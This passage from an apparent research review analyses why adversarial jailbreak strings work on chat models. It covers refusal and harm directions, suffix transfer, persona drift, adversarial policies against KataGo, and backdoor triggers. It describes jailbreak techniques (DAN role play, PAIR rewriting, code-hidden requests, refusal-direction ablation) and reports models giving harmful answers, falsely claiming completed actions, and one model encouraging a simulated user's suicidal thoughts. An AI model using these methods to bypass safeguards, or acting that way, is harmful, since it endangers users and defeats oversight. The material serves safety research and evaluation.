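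Much of a nonsense string's meaning came from words that a person could also pick out. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens one at a time, the tokens whose removal most changed the model's activity were mostly words from the original sentence. When they barred the search from using those words, it did much worse. The meaning also depended on context, since the model's activity came to resemble its activity on the original sentence only as the model processed the question.

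The evaluator's search in the running case rewarded only the opening of a reply, while Duan and colleagues searched for text that preserved a meaning. Their experiments still show that unreadable text can carry information a model has learned to use.

### Strings that carry a style of answer

In *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024), first titled *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, Wei Zhao, Zhe Li and two co-authors studied strings that do act as jailbreaks. They assembled two collections of harmless requests and answers, one with answers in verse and the other with answers set out point by point. For each collection, they searched for a string that would make the model answer in that style whatever the request. Neither search used a harmful request or rewarded a harmful reply.

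On Llama 2 7B chat, each string produced its style in nearly nine out of ten replies to new harmless requests. The researchers then added the strings to 520 harmful requests. The verse string led to no harmful answers, but the point-by-point string led to harmful answers for 68% of the requests. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the rates were 67% for the verse string and 88% for the point-by-point string.

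One plausible explanation is that a model can easily refuse in verse, whereas a reply in numbered steps is nearly always an answer. If so, the point-by-point string worked by strengthening a harmless habit that conflicts with refusing. That would fit Millière's account of competing dispositions and would not be evidence that the model leans towards harm. Readable requests for numbered steps should then also make the model slightly less likely to refuse.

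Zhao, Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They used harmful answers to search for strings, as an attacker would, and then added the strings to harmless requests. One string made Llama 2 reply in bullet points to 79% of harmless requests and give harmful answers to 78% of harmful ones. They suspect the search led to bullet points because so many harmful answers are step-by-step instructions. Some strings had no recognisable effect, and they concede that these may carry no feature or one they failed to notice.

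In the running case, an evaluator without white-box access could do the same check by adding the string to a few dozen harmless requests and comparing the answers with and without it. If the style changes consistently, the string probably carries a pattern that the model learned. If the answers become incoherent or wrong, the string is probably disrupting the model more widely.

A habit that has nothing to do with harm, such as answering point by point, can also displace refusal when there is no nonsense string. GPT-4o answered none of the harmful test requests before Zhao, Li and colleagues trained it further. It answered 73% of them after training on harmless point-by-point answers, compared with 0.5% after training on a random set of harmless answers. The training changed the model, so this result doesn't show that the original GPT-4o was willing to help.

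Some strings dominate the model's activity. Zhao, Li and colleagues compared the activity just before the reply when the model received the request alone, the string alone, or both. For some strings that they had optimised directly as activations, the activity for both correlated strongly with the activity for the string alone (above 0.8) and weakly with that for the request alone (below 0.3). Ben-Tov and colleagues reported in 2025 that nonsense strings which work on many requests tend to dominate the attention of the last tokens before the reply. But the reply in the running case is about chemical weapons, which only the request mentions, so the string cannot have completely removed the request's influence.

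### The refusal direction

If the string leaves the request legible, it must change what the model does with it. To find out how, researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks a particular property of the prompt. They run the model on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

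v = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (2, 0), so only the first number differs, on average, between the two groups. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the subtraction is the same.

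After scaling v to a length of 1, researchers can measure how strongly any prompt activates the direction by computing a · v, where a is the list of activations. They can also change this signal while the model runs, either adding a multiple of v to a to strengthen it or replacing a with a − (a · v)v to remove it. Intervening gives better evidence than measuring, because a signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

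In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this method on 13 open chat models and found that a single direction controlled refusal in each. Removing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found that nonsense strings suppress this direction, early evidence that such strings act on something specific rather than simply scrambling the model.

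In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used the refusal direction to study why a string found for one request often works on others. For each of four small or older chat models, they generated 100 strings for each of 100 harmful questions, then tried each of the 10,000 strings on the other 99 questions.

The distance a string pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction predicted its success much better than the similarity between the question it was found for and the question it was tried on. A push larger by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and about 35 in Llama 2. Similarity between the questions explained less than 5% of the variation in success. This suggests that the strings don't work through the subject of the question, because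 a string found for a question about poisons would then work best on similar questions.

When Ball and colleagues combined the predictors, the push had the largest effect in three of the four models. In the fourth, Vicuna, the push mattered less than how strongly the question activated the refusal direction before the string was added. Changes in other directions had smaller effects, raising the chance of success in two models and lowering it in the other two.

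If a string makes the model less likely to refuse requests in general, its effect is little evidence about the model's attitude to chemical weapons. The evaluator can check for this by trying the string on requests that the model refuses for other reasons, such as requests for personal data.

Strings can also transfer between models. Ball and colleagues found that strings found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen than strings found on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the features that strings activate, using the feature-separating tools that Gorton and Lewis applied to image classifiers. Strings found on different models shared 36% of their most active features on average, compared with 9% for strings and random text. This suggests that separate searches converge on patterns that several models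 have learned. But some of the overlap could arise because strings produced by the same search method tend to contain similar punctuation and code.

### Separating harm from refusal

Chat models usually refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages, called the refusal direction, could reflect the harm, the refusal or both. Ball and colleagues describe it as capturing the model's representation of harmfulness, despite its name. A string that pushes against this direction might therefore keep the model from recognizing the harm or from acting on that recognition.

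Jiachen Zhao, Jing Huang and three co-authors, a different team from the one behind *Unleashing the Unseen*, separated harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They collected harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that models refused, then checked which ordinary requests each group resembled inside the model.

The activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of what the model went on to do. Those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn, clustered by whether the model would refuse. Refusal often seems to form at these markers, since models refused harmful requests much less often when the researchers left the markers out.

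Zhao, Huang and colleagues extracted a harm direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, their similarity was around 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions do different things.

To tell the harm direction from the refusal direction, Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed the model a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They concluded that the harm direction changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction produces refusals without changing that judgement.

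A reader of their forum post questioned what the second result means, because answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely. If so, the model would call the cake harmless whether or not its judgement had changed. In an example from their slides, adding the refusal direction also produced a "No" about making a bomb. The test is therefore good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the model's judgement of harm stays the same when its refusal signal changes.

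Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar separation using a different method. They identified the features that most affected refusal in the chat models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features common to all seven categories as refusal features and the rest, which were specific to subjects such as violence or drugs, as harm features.

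The researchers then forced the harm features to negative values, and activity in the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set of features a hundred times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also sharply reduced the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. So in these models, recognising harm helps to cause refusal.

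The labels are somewhat imprecise. A feature that appears for only some kinds of harmful request may track the subject rather than the danger, and Yeo and colleagues note that some of their features have no obvious connection to harm or refusal. The forum post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* warns that harm directions can also pick up superficial cues, such as particular words. A model might therefore appear to recognise harm when it has only detected a mention of nerve agents.

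### Which signal a jailbreak suppresses

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but that the harm signal remained strong under some of them. In one test, they used the harm signal to detect persuasive jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model Qwen2. It caught 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to spot harmful prompts, caught 17.8%. Qwen2 therefore still registered the harm in most of these cases, which makes it less convincing to explain its compliance by saying that persuasion made the requests seem harmless.

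Yeo and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests with versions reworded to look innocent. In Llama, successful rewordings reduced activity linked to refusal by 40% but activity linked to recognizing harm by only 10%. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%. So the jailbroken Llama's recognition of harm stayed mostly intact, while Gemma's was much weaker.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B affected its harm and refusal signals differently. The DAN role play suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active. A third attack, which hid the request in program code, suppressed both.

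None of this shows what the string in the running case does. Chua and colleagues left nonsense strings out of their analysis because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them. Yeo and colleagues couldn't find nonsense strings that worked on their two models, so they tested readable additions such as the word "fictional". Ball and colleagues used nonsense strings and took their direction from activations at the final token of the prompt, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues found mainly reflect refusal. This suggests that nonsense strings suppress refusal, but Ball and colleagues did not separately measure how the strings affect the model's recognition of harm.

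The evaluator should therefore measure both signals with and without the string. If the harm signal disappears along with the refusal, the string probably kept the model from recognising the request as harmful. That would support the narrow-rule explanation or a failure of perception, and the model's reply would be weak evidence of how it treats harm that it recognises. The result is harder to interpret if the harm signal remains.

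### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues support Millière's point that tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a weakness they called shallow safety alignment in 2024. If whether a model refuses depends on how its reply starts, a string selected only for producing "Sure, here is" can lead to a full set of instructions, because training does little to make the model stop later.

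In more recent work, Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal signals inside models as they wrote harmful replies, after the opening. Both signals came back strongly under DAN and PAIR, even where the attack had suppressed one of them in the prompt, and more weakly under the program-code attack. The models still kept writing, and Chua and colleagues conclude that the signals returned too late to change the course of the reply.

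They describe this as the model knowing what it is producing, but that may be too strong. They found the harm direction for replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so the signal may partly reflect the subject of the words already written. Any model that writes about explosives will have activity related to explosives. The return of the refusal signal is harder to explain this way. It suggests that refusal can prevent a harmful reply from starting but may not stop one already in progress.

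Chua and colleagues then trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, in the prompt and during the reply. The average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak fell to less than a quarter of its original level in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models did not refuse more harmless requests or lose general ability. A weak connection between recognising harm and refusing was therefore probably one cause of the original failures. The result doesn't show whether the training repaired a connection that the attacks had broken or built one that had hardly existed.

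### A disabled brake or an unconnected warning light

Suppose the evaluator finds that, when the string is present, the harm signal stays strong but the refusal signal falls to almost nothing. One interpretation is that recognising harm normally makes the model refuse, and the string interrupts that process. On this reading, the model had a working disposition against causing harm, and the attacker broke the mechanism that carried it out.

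The rival interpretation is that recognising harm never governed the model's actions. A model trained on internet text can classify a request as dangerous because the classification helps it predict text, just as a librarian can shelve a book under "poisons" without any view on poisoning. On this view, refusal was a separate learned response that usually occurred in the same situations, and once the string suppressed it, nothing else prevented the model from complying.

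Both interpretations predict a strong harm signal, a weak refusal signal and a competent answer, so observing all three doesn't favour either. The harm signal partly supports the premise in the February 2026 post that the model knows better. It is evidence that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that this distinction gives the model a reason to refuse.

The experiments on ordinary requests count against the strict form of the rival view. When Yeo and colleagues weakened the harm features, refusal weakened too, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues produced refusals by adding the harm direction. The model's representation of harm therefore affects its output, but it might only trigger a learned formula that begins "I'm sorry", without affecting the rest of what the model does.

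Some evidence supports this weaker form of the rival view. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the harm signal almost unchanged in models that had been further trained to accept harmful requests. The same recognition of harm can therefore exist in a model that refuses and in one that complies. The models that Chua and colleagues studied also kept writing harmful text while their harm signals were high.

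Evidence from earlier in training is less clear. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that harm directions taken from late in a model's first stage of training, when it only predicts text, have a modest effect on the finished chat model. Directions taken after later tuning began have a much larger effect. This might mean that models first learn harm as a description, which tuning then connects to behaviour. It might also mean that tuning rearranges the model's activations, so the older directions no longer fit as well.

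To separate the two views, an experimenter would have to change the harm signal while preventing the refusal signal from responding. Imagine a driver whose brakes have failed. A driver who wants to avoid a crash will change down, sound the horn or steer towards a hedge, while one who doesn't care will do none of these things. A model that cannot refuse can still act on its recognition of harm by adding a warning, leaving out a dangerous step, suggesting something safer or breaking off. The two views make different predictions about whether it will:

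| Change inside the model | If the string disabled a brake | If recognising harm never governed action |
|---|---|---|
| No string, harm signal lowered | The model refuses less | Refusals stay about the same |
| String present, refusal signal restored | Refusals return | Refusals return |
| Refusal signal held down, harm signal raised and lowered | Answers become more and less guarded | Answers stay equally helpful |

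Yeo and colleagues have largely run the first test, and their results fit the brake view better. The second test can confirm that the string acts through the refusal signal, but it can't distinguish between the views. The third matters most because it would show whether recognising harm influences anything besides refusal. None of these studies ran it with nonsense strings.

The third test needs controls. The experimenter should also change random directions by the same amount, since any large disturbance might make a model more hesitant. Changing a direction for a neutral subject, such as general chemistry, would show whether the answers change only because the text seems more technical. Human readers should judge the answers without knowing which change produced them. They should also check that the chemistry is still correct, because a model that has become less capable can omit a dangerous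 step by mistake.

If the model's answers were clearly more guarded, that would be good evidence that it has something like a value against causing harm, and that the string blocked only the most obvious expression of that value. Unchanged answers would be weaker evidence that it lacks such a value, because developers mostly train models to refuse outright, and a model may never have learned to hold back in subtler ways. Still, if recognizing harm can only lead the model to apologize, that recognition would barely count as a value.

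The result also affects how the evaluator should expect the model to behave when nobody is attacking it. If the string disabled a mechanism that keeps the model from doing harm, the model's good conduct on ordinary requests is a fair guide to its conduct on others, provided that attackers can't reach that mechanism. If recognising harm only ever triggered an apology, the model could do damage without the string, in any task where the harmful step doesn't look like a request it should refuse.

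## Checking whether the behaviour pursues a goal

Once the model in the running case has stopped refusing, the evaluator can ask whether it is pursuing a goal. In a malign failure, a system stays competent and serves an end that nobody intended. Jailbroken models usually do stay competent. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger Claude models keep most of their abilities under a jailbreak. So the failure is not a general breakdown, but competence alone doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal of its own, because it may just be doing what the attacker directs.

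If the model had a goal of its own, the goal would affect what it does when nobody has told it what to do next. Suppose the evaluator leaves the string in the conversation and asks for help planning a stock count at a chemical warehouse. A model that merely obeys will plan the count, while one that aims to spread weapons might plan it so that missing chemicals go unnoticed. One answer like that could be an accident, so the evaluator should look for the same slant in many unrelated tasks. The evaluator can also block whatever the model is doing and see whether it finds another way to the same result.

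The behaviour should also outlast the input that triggered it. This is awkward to test in a chat model, because a string's effect ends with the conversation. Within one conversation, the evaluator can delete the string but keep the harmful reply. If the model continues the behaviour, its own earlier words may be the reason, as with the models that Carlini and colleagues studied. As a control, the evaluator can paste the same reply into a conversation that never contained the string. If the model continues just as readily there, the reply's text explains the persistence.

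Agents, models that work through many steps with tools, can also save notes and read them later. If an agent left itself an instruction to keep working on the weapon after the conversation ended, that would be much better evidence of a goal than the recipe was, because the attacker had asked only for a recipe.

### Where a goal would have to come from

Christiano's argument that only training makes a part of a model intelligent also gives some hope of catching malign failures in advance. A malign failure must come from a part of the model that was already active in training, where conditions happened to make it behave well. Researchers can therefore look for it in the model's internal activity on real training data, without imagining every input the model might meet. The argument doesn't help with benign failures, which take no intelligence and could start anywhere in the network.

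Christiano illustrated the point with imaginary aliens who use human evolution to produce mathematicians. The aliens give people problems to solve, and people solve them because they believe they will die otherwise. Tests of behaviour would show only diligence, especially after generations of selection had removed everyone who slacked. If the aliens could look inside people's heads, they might discover that the diligence depended on the threat and would end at the first chance of escape. People would already have those thoughts during the tests, before anyone had tried to escape.

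Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that looking only at training data assumes a system will not generalise well beyond that data. Shah had some sympathy for this assumption but was not confident that it holds for a generally intelligent system. Christiano replied that the argument doesn't need it, because machinery that became intelligent in training may work well in new situations. Shah accepted this, having first read the argument as saying that behaviour could not be intelligent outside the training data. Shah's other doubt remains, which is that tools for looking inside a model add some safety but can't guarantee it, because they may not reveal every possible failure in a form that people understand.

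The corrected version of the argument applies to the running case, where the model replies competently to a string very unlike ordinary training text. The string is also too short to encode a way of planning towards a new goal. So if the model does pursue a goal when given the string, the evaluator should be able to find the same mechanisms in use on ordinary tasks.

However, the argument rules out less now than it did in 2018, because developers now train models to plan over many steps towards whatever goal a user sets. Models use this ability all the time, and a malign failure would only have to direct it at a different goal. Evaluators therefore learn little from finding it in use during a jailbreak. They can learn more by testing where the goal came from. To do this, they can keep the adversarial string but change the request, for example from building a weapon to planning a birthday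 party. If the model switches to the party and plans it with equal care, the goal came from the prompt.

### Complying with harm and volunteering it

Obedience to an attacker would explain why a model gives harmful help to people who ask for it, but not why it brings up harm when a user asks about something innocent. The second behaviour is characteristic of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions.

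An evaluator can measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it answers innocent questions decently, with and without the string. If compliance jumps and the answers to innocent questions stay decent, the string has probably made the model obedient. If the model also starts to praise tyrants when someone asks for a dinner-party topic, something broader has changed. Decent answers are not conclusive, because common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

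Models that comply equally often can still differ considerably in other ways. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three methods to remove the safeguards from two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained some copies to imitate harmful answers, rewarded others for complying with harmful requests, and edited the weights of others to suppress the refusal direction. All three kinds of copy scored close to the maximum on a five-point scale of harmfulness.

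When Kabir and Tiganj asked the copies that had learned from rewards about the same harmful requests, the copies still rated them as violations and said a safe assistant should refuse, much as the original models did. An instruction to reflect on safety standards before answering cut the copies' average harmfulness from 5.0 to 1.0 in Qwen and to 2.7 in Llama. We would not expect a model that pursued harm for its own sake to give it up so easily.

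Kabir and Tiganj contrast this with the copies trained by imitation, which were much worse at judging requests and, they say, hardly responded to reflection. This holds for Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but the score of the Llama trained by imitation fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as much as that of the rewarded Llama. Responding to reflection is therefore not a reliable sign that a model has kept its judgement of harm.

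When given impossible requests, the rewarded copies also claimed to have completed actions they had no means of taking and made up information about things that do not exist. Further training greatly reduced these false claims without making the models any safer. Pretending to do something impossible would not help a model pursue a harmful goal, so the more natural explanation is that the rewards had taught these models never to refuse a request.

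Two other results are less reassuring. Copies that Kabir and Tiganj rewarded for only one category of harm complied almost as fully with requests in other categories, averaging about 4.6 out of 5. This spread is as consistent with obedience as with a harmful goal, because someone had asked for every answer. In Llama, the rewards also shifted answers on personality questionnaires that measure the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. That shift is some evidence of a change in character, although the questionnaires record how a model describes itself rather than what it does.

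These experiments changed the models' weights, which a string cannot do, so they don't establish what happened in the running case. But they show that a model can be extremely harmful on request while its judgement of harm is intact and it shows no sign of wanting the harm.

### Leaving the default persona

If the string replaced the assistant with another character, the evaluator has to ask what that character is after. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default persona. They had three chat models play 275 characters, ranging from a consultant to a ghost, and recorded the activations while each character answered the same set of questions. They also recorded the models answering as themselves, and then subtracted:

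Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average activations in other roles)

The further a reply's activations lie along this direction, the more the model behaves like its usual self. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was a leading system at the time.

Readable role-play prompts can move a model away from the assistant end and greatly change its behaviour. When a prompt assigned the model a character who was likely to comply, between 65.3% and 88.5% of replies to harmful questions were harmful, depending on the model, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the role play. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations back towards the assistant end, harmful replies became much rarer. The models usually still engaged with the question but steered it towards something harmless. In Qwen and Llama,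 just stopping the activations from falling below their typical level removed nearly 60% of the harmful replies without lowering scores on tests of ability. The shift in persona was therefore probably part of the cause of the harmful replies.

Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon, for example, are at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. An evaluator can therefore use the axis to detect that the model has left its usual character, but not to determine the new character's goals.

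The new characters also don't seem to have lasted long. In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading, and it gave unethical help for several turns. When the user moved on to ordinary requests for explanations, its activations drifted back to the assistant's range. The user then asked how to get a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the runs. This was a single case, but it fits the wider data, in which a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. A character with its own aim should have kept it when the subject changed.

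Models also left the default persona when nobody was attacking them. Conversations about coding and writing kept them close to it, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI drew them away. In one of these, Llama ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. If we judge failures by whether the model volunteers harm, this is more worrying than most jailbreaks, because the user had come for comfort. But the model seems to have been following the user's mood rather than steering the user toward any outcome.

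When a model has a bad character, researchers can sometimes detect when it becomes active. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a model deliberately trained to have an evil character. Successful jailbreaks that appealed to this character strongly activated the direction representing it inside the model, while plain malicious requests, which failed, left that direction near its normal level. An evaluator who suspects a hidden persona can look for a similar jump, but first needs some idea of what that persona is.

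It is less clear whether optimised strings have any of these effects. Lu and colleagues' main experiments used readable prompts and natural conversations. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tested nonsense strings, though not against the Assistant Axis. They used synthetic stories to find directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. They then measured which directions the strings shifted most in three small chat models, just before the models replied. The strings pushed the models towards "harmful-content generation", "secret disclosure" and "proxy objectives", among others.

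Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can come from a neighbouring or correlated concept, so a "proxy objective" may not be an unintended goal. They also picked out the largest shifts from more than a thousand candidates. Pushing back against the dangerous directions weakened the attack. In Qwen3-8B it cut the average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 for random pushes of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B the score fell less, from 0.340 to 0.201. The directions therefore matter to the jailbreak, but this doesn't show that the model was pursuing a goal, because a push away from harmful content would block a harmful answer whatever the model was aiming at.

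There is some reason to doubt that a new character wrote the reply in the running case. Practical how-to questions were among the messages that kept models in their default persona, and a reply that starts with "Sure, here is" and goes on to give instructions sounds like the ordinary assistant answering such a question. But Lu and colleagues rarely saw harmful answers from models at the assistant end of the axis. An evaluator with white-box access can measure where the reply falls on that axis.

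Another check is whether strengthening refusal is enough to stop the attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that it was not enough for role-play attacks, which also inject a persona. In one model, amplifying the refusal signal alone left 38% of these attacks working, and suppressing the persona alone left 79.5%. Doing both left 17.5%. If an adversarial string acts only on refusal, strengthening refusal should be enough to stop it.

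The default persona may also be weaker in some languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the persona's direction in English with its direction in other languages. The similarity was 0.918 for languages with plentiful training text but 0.713 for those with little, where the persona's signal was also fainter. This suggests that a request for help with weapons might also succeed in Zulu because the persona that would refuse it is only partly present, even if the rule against helping is intact.

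### Losing at Go without wanting to lose

Go programs offer a cleaner case than any chat model because we know their goal. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Each tries to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These attackers won nearly every game against it, though they played so oddly that human amateurs could beat them.

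Their earliest successful attack depended on a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them, and KataGo would win. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are meant for computers, the stones stay on the board and prevent KataGo from scoring the area around them. KataGo passed anyway, and the attacker won by passing too. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, that is, without looking ahead. After a simple patch prevented KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

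KataGo's developers had trained and configured it for the Tromp-Taylor rules, so passing was a mistake by its own objective. One could argue that it hardly failed at Go, though, because it had won by the standards of most human players. The attack is also a poor example of a deep misunderstanding, since it exploited a gap between two ways of scoring, and adding one rule closed that gap.

The attack that Wang and colleagues found after adding the patch exposed a real misjudgement of the board. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human novice can learn to see the danger, but KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions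 per move, a setting at which it is superhuman. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer.

Nothing in these games suggests that KataGo had stopped trying to win. Its search favours moves that it estimates will lead to victory, and those estimates were wrong. The attacker's success rate also fell as KataGo searched more, to 82% at a million positions per move and 72% at ten million. If the attacker's strange play had given KataGo the goal of losing, more search should have helped it to lose. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* likewise attributes much of the vulnerability of today's systems to incompetence, and notes that KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting.

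The misjudgement has been very hard to train away. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

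| Defence | Fresh attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
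| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and then a rule against repeating an earlier position stops it from recapturing. The defended programs easily beat the attackers they had trained against, and new attacks often took more computing power to find. But attacks using slightly different rings still worked, though a human would find all the rings about equally easy to handle. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. The vision transformer shared the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it.

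A failure can therefore be catastrophic, repeatable and resistant to years of correction without any change of goal. KataGo's persistent losses don't show that it never learned to try to win. This is a reason to doubt the February 2026 post's argument that the persistence of jailbreaks is evidence that models never learned good values. The comparison is limited because KataGo has one fixed objective and outputs its expected chance of winning at every move, while a chat model has no such output and whether it has a goal is in dispute.

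The effect of extra search suggests a test for chat models. If the string caused a mistake, letting the model reason longer before it answers should bring back some refusals. If the model were pursuing a harmful goal, longer reasoning should make it better at causing harm. An obedient model would also get better at causing harm, so the test can identify a mistake but can't distinguish obedience from malice.

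### Systematic and erratic errors

Some researchers have tried to measure directly whether AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being, in their phrase, a "hot mess". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias and no variance. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

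error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The measure runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was much more erratic, although about equally accurate, so the extra time that hard questions take can't be the only reason. But telling models to reason for longer usually made them slightly less erratic. An evaluator who runs the extra-reasoning test should therefore set the amount of reasoning in advance, not compare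 replies that happened to be long or short.

Larger models made fewer errors overall. Among the Qwen3 models, the remaining errors became more systematic with size on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

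The conclusion is plausible for the kinds of task in the study, but those tasks have known right answers, and the researchers think the models' training rewarded roughly the right thing. They point out that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could become the main kind of error as models improve. The study also used models from 2025, which are well behind the current ones, and did not test them under attack.

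Systematic error doesn't prove that a model is pursuing a wrong goal, because a consistent misconception looks the same in this measure. KataGo loses consistently to the ring attack, so nearly all of its error there is bias, yet it is trying to win throughout. Erratic error is more informative, because a model whose failures follow no pattern is unlikely to be pursuing a goal.

For an optimised string, the measure can mislead in another way. Suppose we score a refusal as 0 and compliance as 1, and the model complies with probability p. Refusal is the right answer, so the average squared error is p. The bias is also p, which makes the squared bias p² and the variance p − p². Dividing the variance by the error gives

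error-incoherence = (p − p²) / p = 1 − p

A string that works 95% of the time therefore has an incoherence of only 5%, which makes the failure look highly systematic. The figure is low because the attacker's search selected the string for its reliability. A weak string on the same model would have a much higher incoherence.

The evaluator can avoid this by measuring behaviour that the search did not reward. With the string in place, the evaluator gives the model several dozen unrelated tasks and runs each one many times. Readers then describe any harm they find in the replies, without knowing which replies came with the string. If the string merely damaged something, the harm should vary from run to run and serve no common purpose. If the model is only obedient, it should do little harm that nobody requested. If the failure is malign, the model would do unrequested harm that keeps serving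 the same end, whichever attacker's string is in place.

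## Telling an accidental weakness from a hidden trigger

A string that means nothing to people can still be a signal to the model. A burglar alarm's code is a few arbitrary digits, and the alarm is working as designed when it responds to them. If someone had trained the model in the running case to stop refusing whenever it saw a certain sequence of tokens, that sequence might look just like the evaluator's twenty tokens, and the model would still refuse every plain request, as it does now. This possibility is the best reason not to dismiss nonsense inputs as noise.

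A trigger is an input pattern that switches on a behaviour the model has learned to show only when that pattern is present. Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor or a trojan. When a trigger works, the model is not malfunctioning. An evaluator whose search finds an input that causes unwanted behaviour therefore needs to know whether the input exploits a weakness that nobody put there or triggers a response the model learned in training.

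### Models trained to wait for a signal

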